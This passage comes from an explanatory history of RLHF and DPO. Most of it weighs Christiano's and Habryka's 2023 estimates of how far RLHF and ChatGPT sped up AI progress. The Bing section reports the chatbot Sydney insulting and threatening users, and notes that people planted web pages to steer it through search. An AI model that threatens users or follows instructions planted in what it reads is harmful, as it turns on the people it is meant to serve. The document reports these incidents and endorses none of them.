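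Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the chosen answer ten times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the difference is 0.1 × (2.30 + 0.69), or 0.30, and the loss falls to 0.55.

DPO requires two models in memory, where PPO requires three or four. The model doesn't have to write anything during training, and DPO uses no value model or fixed score for unfinished outputs. This removes most of the problems that Huang's team and the Fudan group had struggled with. But developers still need comparison data, and DPO was less accurate in one test. When Huang's team trained DPO models and ordinary reward models on the same data, the rewards implied by DPO predicted people's choices less accurately at all three model sizes.

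Small developers were using DPO within months, including Hugging Face for Zephyr, the Allen Institute for Tülu and the French company Mistral for Mixtral. Meta also adopted it. In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, Meta said it chose supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO over more complex reinforcement learning, which it considered less stable and harder to scale. A year earlier, Meta had made PPO work for Llama 2 at some expense, but it dropped the method for Llama 3.

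Reinforcement learning came back in 2025 with a different source of reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released that January, mainly on problems whose answers a program can check. It used a reward model only in a later stage, to make the answers more helpful. Meta announced in April 2025 that it had trained Llama 4 with light supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then light DPO. By 2026 engineering work had moved on to training models to act as agents. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) lists trlX among the earlier systems, alongside DeepSeek's software for running large numbers of sandboxes, the isolated environments where a model can practice using tools.

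## How much the RLHF work sped up AI: the estimates and the dispute

On 25 January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* to defend his past work at OpenAI. Habryka, who runs the forum where it appeared, disagreed at length in the comments. Both men think advanced AI could end in catastrophe, so both counted faster progress as a possible harm. In their exchange, they put figures on how much RLHF had sped up AI.

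### A few days against ten billion dollars

Christiano argued that RLHF didn't yet do much for AI companies' earnings, because they could get nearly as far by training a model to imitate good answers and could fix many of the obvious faults with cruder tricks. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought that by then companies would want it enough to develop it themselves. He also thought that safety researchers usually add little to AI progress, because there are few of them and they aren't trying to speed it up.

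He later added a footnote because readers had interpreted the essay in very different ways. His wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had made progress a few tenths of a percent faster from 2017 to 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of the 1,461 days in those four years is a little over four days.

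Habryka was baffled that anyone could think this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion in extra AI investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and he credited RLHF with most of that.

He also doubted that anyone else would have done it soon. No other lab focused on making AI more capable had built an RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which had many of the same people, and DeepMind, where a former colleague of Christiano's ran it. Habryka added that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without anyone doing it. The gap was almost two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

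Christiano replied that other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with the public, whereas developers had used its earlier models, and anyone could now try it easily. People also hadn't noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. He thought somebody was going to close that gap between perception and reality, probably OpenAI itself when it released GPT-4. He accepted that one could reasonably call the release of ChatGPT a very destructive decision, but he objected to treating all the investment that followed as money that would otherwise never have come.

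Christiano also said that Schulman would have done RLHF without him. Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3. Habryka was unconvinced because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the idea if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialization. Christiano doubted that because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

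Schulman's account supports Christiano on the timing. He told Patel in 2024 that GPT-2 hadn't quite convinced him and that he changed direction only after GPT-3. But by then his colleagues at OpenAI had already published RLHF results on a language model. His account shows that he would have worked on language models without their example, but not whether he would have used human feedback as soon.

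### From dollars to weeks

Christiano's first objection to the $10 billion estimate was that many other factors also affected AI investment, including the founding of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the surprising effectiveness of transformers. If each of these got credit on Habryka's scale, he said, their combined effects would far exceed the variation in AI investment to be explained.

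So he asked Habryka how much investment there was. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion going to startups and new organizations and the rest spent inside companies like Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could easily swing by 50% from year to year, and that about half of the swing depended on which products took off. By that estimate, $50 billion to $125 billion depended on products, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of that. Habryka thought this was a fair share for the biggest AI product in years.

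This settled much of the argument. Christiano hadn't realized that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. Adding $10 billion to a total of $200 billion to $500 billion is an increase of only 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with that. He also corrected his own earlier objection, noting that variances must add up to 100% but effects needn't. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

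Another commenter thought the total was inflated. If each new employee cost $300,000 in salary and twice that in equipment, a big technology company investing $50 billion in a year would be hiring about 55,000 people on top of its existing 100,000 to 200,000 staff. The commenter guessed that the major companies would together spend closer to $50 billion. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for startups gives $150 billion, and $10 billion is about 7% of that. A smaller total would make ChatGPT look more important, provided the $10 billion is right. Nobody in the discussion measured that figure; Habryka guessed it and then checked that it wasn't absurd.

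Christiano then guessed that 2% to 5% more investment might bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, by one to two weeks. He guessed less than one week if the increase lasted a single year.

Christiano didn't show his working, but a simple model gives an idea of his assumptions. If progress were proportional to money, 2% to 5% more money for a year would add 1.0 to 2.6 weeks of progress. His figure is lower, so he must have thought extra money produces less than a proportional amount of progress. He did mention diminishing returns and the importance of skilled people.

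Overall, he estimated that AI would have been delayed by one to four weeks if OpenAI simply hadn't released ChatGPT. The estimate allowed for ways of speeding up AI besides money, and he said he hadn't thought about it much.

Habryka estimated a speedup of 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the money that followed ChatGPT to go much more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, so he multiplied its effect by three to five. He had long guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research.

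That could produce his multiplier if one ordinary AI dollar in ten goes to AGI research, compared with between half and nine-tenths of the ChatGPT money. The average ordinary dollar would then be worth 0.19 of a research dollar, and the average ChatGPT dollar 0.55 to 0.91, which is 2.9 to 4.8 times as much.

Applying a multiplier of three to five to Christiano's one to two weeks gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka's estimate was higher because he also counted a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and the likelihood that early investment attracts more. A few days later the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. That increase would take his estimate from 8 to 16 weeks up to 12 to 24.

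The two men's assumptions differed on four points:

| Question | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much progress did the extra money buy? | No more per dollar than other AI investment | Three to five times as much per dollar |
| Would the public have noticed soon anyway? | Yes, probably with GPT-4 | He didn't think ChatGPT was bound to happen |
| How much did ChatGPT intensify the race? | It had some effects beyond the money | Probably some, with a small chance of a huge effect |
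| How much of ChatGPT's impact came from RLHF? | Little, as training on good example dialogues would have done about as well | At least half |

Christiano's second point could greatly reduce the $10 billion figure. He suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion a year, and GPT-4 would have done the same 15 weeks later, then ChatGPT itself added 15 weeks' worth, or $2.9 billion. That assumes OpenAI would have kept to its plan to release a chat assistant with GPT-4, which was far from certain.

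Habryka was as worried about the number of companies in the race as about the timing, and estimates in weeks don't capture that concern. He thought Microsoft and Google were much less careful than the leaders of the AI labs, and that having both of them competing would make regulation harder. Another commenter thought it could make regulation easier, because large companies often welcome rules that cost their smaller rivals more. Christiano later expressed a similar general view to Habryka's, telling Patel in October 2023 that he thought most of the harm ultimately comes from lots of people being able to develop AI.

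### What reinforcement learning added

Habryka thought his main disagreement with Christiano was whether OpenAI could have made ChatGPT by supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues. He expected that writing the training data would have been much more painful, and that the resulting model would have been harder to control. In particular, it would have been harder to stop the model from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought the earlier chatbots had failed because their base models were far weaker than GPT-3.5. He agreed that supervised fine-tuning worked less well, but he thought the public would have reacted to the resulting model in much the same way.

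The closest thing to a direct test is comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003. OpenAI built both on GPT-3.5, but trained the first with FeedME and the second with PPO. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One commenter, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for about a year, saw a big jump from the original GPT-3 to 002 and a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another had run small Turing tests on 002 with unimpressive results, and noticed on the day ChatGPT came out that it was much better at conversation. These two impressions don't conflict, because following instructions and holding a conversation are different skills.

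The comparison could also be off in either direction. OpenAI said it generally used the best data available when it trained each model, so 003 may have had better data as well as a different method, which would make reinforcement learning's contribution look larger than it was. But some of the outputs that 002 learned to imitate may have come from RLHF models, which would make the contribution look smaller.

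Research on other models suggests that imitation competes well with RLHF on ordinary requests. Meta's LIMA, trained only by imitation, generally held up well against text-davinci-003 but gave unsafe answers to several of the malicious prompts. This fits a guess by a commenter on Christiano's essay that the two methods differ modestly in producing good answers and more in avoiding bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot has to worry about bad answers, but users may care less because they can ask for several answers and use the best one.

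Schulman, the best-placed witness, thought that outsiders could have come close to ChatGPT with several rounds of supervised training on edited versions of the model's own outputs. He told Patel that one round on human-written answers wouldn't be enough, because a person may write an answer that the model isn't capable of producing, and the model can't fit that example however good it is. The model is more likely to be able to produce an edited version of its own answer.

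Christiano could cite this as evidence that OpenAI didn't strictly need reinforcement learning, while Habryka could point out that plain imitation wasn't enough and that the substitute was laborious ("non-trivial", in Schulman's words) and already looked a bit like reinforcement learning.

Between GPT-4's release and that interview, OpenAI raised the model's score on a public leaderboard by about 100 Elo points. In Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Schulman said that most of the gain came from post-training, meaning everything done after the base model is trained. He credited more and better data, new kinds of annotation, and repeated rounds of release and data collection, and didn't single out reinforcement learning.

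Meta's later choices support the same conclusion. It had dropped PPO by the time it released its Llama 3.1 models in July 2024, but it still paid for human comparisons. Since a wealthy company could do without it, Christiano was probably right that reinforcement learning was replaceable. The evidence that human judgements of the model's outputs were replaceable is much weaker, and working out how to collect and use those judgements was also part of the RLHF researchers' work.

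### Bing's chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft began letting people try a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Users soon learned its internal code name, Sydney, and posted conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. Habryka returned to the discussion and cited this as new evidence. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF. If so, Habryka wrote, Microsoft had spent a few months on the next best technology and got an "economically unviable" product, while ChatGPT, built with RLHF, had succeeded. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix Sydney.

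One reply was that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had been trained with reinforcement learning. Habryka was skeptical and offered to bet that, if Microsoft only added more supervised training, its chatbot would still go wrong much more badly than ChatGPT.

Another commenter argued that tests on ordinary, well-behaved prompts are little help in predicting what happens when users are hostile. These users had an extra way to manipulate Bing because it could search the web, and people were putting up pages to steer it.

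Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4, but how it was trained seems never to have been publicly settled. The difference in base models weakens Habryka's comparison with ChatGPT. Schulman recalled that OpenAI's own first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 were also sometimes unhinged, so a GPT-4 chatbot could misbehave badly even when OpenAI trained it.

"Economically unviable" was too strong in any case. Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges at first, kept the service going and renamed it Copilot later that year. The limit was the sort of crude fix that Christiano had said companies could fall back on, but it also made the product worse, which supports Habryka's side of the dispute.

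### Research, publication and release

Part of the gap between "a few days" and "8 to 16 weeks" comes from comparing different things. OpenAI did the research, published it and released ChatGPT, but it could have done the research without publishing it, or published it without releasing ChatGPT.

| Estimate | What it compares the real world with | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: a few days | Christiano hadn't worked on RLHF or early language models at OpenAI | One person's research, some of it not on RLHF |
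| Christiano: 1 to 4 weeks | OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT | The release |
| Habryka: $10 billion, or 8 to 16 weeks | ChatGPT hadn't existed | The product, with at least half the credit going to RLHF |

Christiano's estimate of 1 to 4 weeks and Habryka's of 8 to 16 weeks can be roughly compared, and Habryka's is four to eight times as large. Habryka would attribute at least half of his estimate to RLHF, or at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano would attribute much less than half of his. Christiano's figure of a few days can't be compared directly with either, because other people worked on RLHF too.

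Neither man estimated the effect of publishing. OpenAI could have released ChatGPT on the same day even if it had kept all its research secret from 2019 on, so publication could only have sped up other companies or changed what they thought was worth doing. Some were slow to react. Interconnects' *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF* (2023) reports that by late October, companies that had been skeptical, such as Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for businesses, were trying hard to hire engineers to build RLHF. The InstructGPT paper had been public for almost 20 months by then, and ChatGPT for almost 11.

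The research may also have sped up AI by giving OpenAI a reason to build larger language models. In a conversation among its founders that Anthropic released in 2024, Amodei said that RLHF was the whole reason for scaling up language models at OpenAI, because the existing ones weren't smart enough for it. If he is right, the wish to do RLHF helped to produce GPT-2 and GPT-3, which mattered more to AI progress than anything RLHF did for ChatGPT. Another founder immediately added that the safety team also wanted to forecast AI trends so that people would take it seriously.

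Christiano rejected a stronger version of this claim in the comments on his essay. When someone wrote that GPT had begun as an alignment strategy, he answered that ordinary researchers working on language at Google had introduced transformers, and that Alec Radford had introduced generative pre-training, the basis of the GPT models, "with no relationship to alignment". Both accounts can be true, because Christiano was talking about how GPT was invented and Amodei about how it was scaled up. Amodei has a reason to remember the scaling as safety work, since his company still makes large models and presents this as part of its safety mission.

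Christiano thought the strongest case against him was that safety-minded people had helped train language models at all, and that RLHF was a lesser matter. If Amodei is right, the RLHF work is hard to separate from the training of language models.

### Whether the work could have waited

Before ChatGPT, some people in AI safety had already asked whether product teams should do this work instead. In 2022, after *Sam Marks's Shortform* defended RLHF as a possible ingredient of alignment, a commenter set out the opposing view without fully endorsing it. On this view, AI companies would train on human feedback anyway because they want products that behave as intended, so the few safety researchers should instead study how RLHF will fall short. The commenter also worried that RLHF should count as capabilities research, since doing it early helps companies bring products to market and frees their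 staff for other things.

Marks agreed with this as a rule of thumb. He made an exception for versions that product teams were unlikely to try, such as attempts by the safety organization Redwood Research to get a model's error rate extremely low. Another participant pointed out that companies and governments would eventually run into RLHF's failures, and that it would help to have a body of research ready by then.

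Christiano answered that researchers should try basic RLHF before the complicated methods meant to fix it, and that those methods use RLHF as a component anyway. He thought that companies were adopting RLHF sooner than they otherwise would, and counted this as a success. About eight months later, he argued that the commercial effect had been small. The two views are compatible but in tension, because the earlier adoption that brought the safety benefits forward also brought the products forward.

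A commenter on the 2023 essay argued that if others would have done RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. Christiano replied that most science mainly has the effect of making things happen sooner and in a different way, and that one has to weigh the harm against the good. That is a fair answer, but it means the case for his work depends on what safety researchers did with the extra time.

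He conceded that the early start had helped less than he had hoped. To him, the strongest argument that his work hadn't mattered was that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on models like GPT-3 and only started working on later ones. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to do RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches better suited to small models. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting at a much smaller model size than they did.

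He still thought that holding back RLHF would have been a mistake, because people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once they realized their error. He preferred that the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, since spending that starts lower has more room to rise suddenly.

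He also expected researchers to do most of the useful safety work once they had systems close to being dangerous, which would make an extra month in 2020 worth less than an extra month later. He compared avoiding anything that makes AI do what people want to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn the public against taxes.

Three weeks later the AI safety company Conjecture replied with *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), which rejected the idea that someone else would soon have done RLHF. Conjecture argued that few machine learning researchers work at the cutting edge and that they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT, so something that looks obvious to one expert can go undone for years. It gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. For a few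 years hardly anyone knew about it outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models. Once the technique was widely known, labs trained their models to use it and the models improved significantly.

Conjecture also used the example against the idea of releasing abilities early to avoid a sudden jump. Finding out what an existing model can do is a way of making AI more capable, and the company thought nobody knew how to tell which abilities were safe.

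Conjecture's argument about growth is weaker. It drew AI progress as an exponential curve and said that a small push early on has large effects later. If capabilities double every year, a one-week head start makes them about 1.3% higher at every later date. The absolute gap grows, but AI still reaches any given level exactly one week sooner. The head start gets longer only if early progress also speeds up later progress, for instance by attracting money and new companies, as Habryka thought ChatGPT had done.

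The company had a better case when it warned that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher excuses them the same way. Ten people who each brought powerful AI forward by Christiano's roughly four days would together have brought it forward by about six weeks.

### Could someone have done it in 2018?

According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, Schulman said in an interview that with full hindsight a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. He compared this to nanoGPT, a small program, written by one person, that trains language models on one machine. TeamDay's summaries word the remark slightly differently, so his exact phrasing is uncertain. The interview took place in August 2025 or later, because he mentioned using GPT-5 Pro for literature searches, and he had left OpenAI by then.

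TeamDay's interpretation that the obstacle was knowledge and conviction, rather than computing or team size, goes beyond what he said. People have used nanoGPT to reproduce a small version of GPT-2, which is a long way from GPT-3.5. A handful of people in 2018 would have needed either a very large computing budget or, as part of the hindsight, the more efficient training methods that researchers worked out later.

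Even so, the remark is awkward for Christiano's side of the argument. If a few people with the right knowledge could have done it in 2018, a very valuable product was possible for about four years before anyone made it, so "someone would have done it" is a poor guide to when they would have. The remark doesn't clearly support Habryka either, because RLHF was only one of the things those people would have needed to know. In 2017 Christiano and Radford tried human feedback on the best language model they had, and it didn't look worth pursuing.
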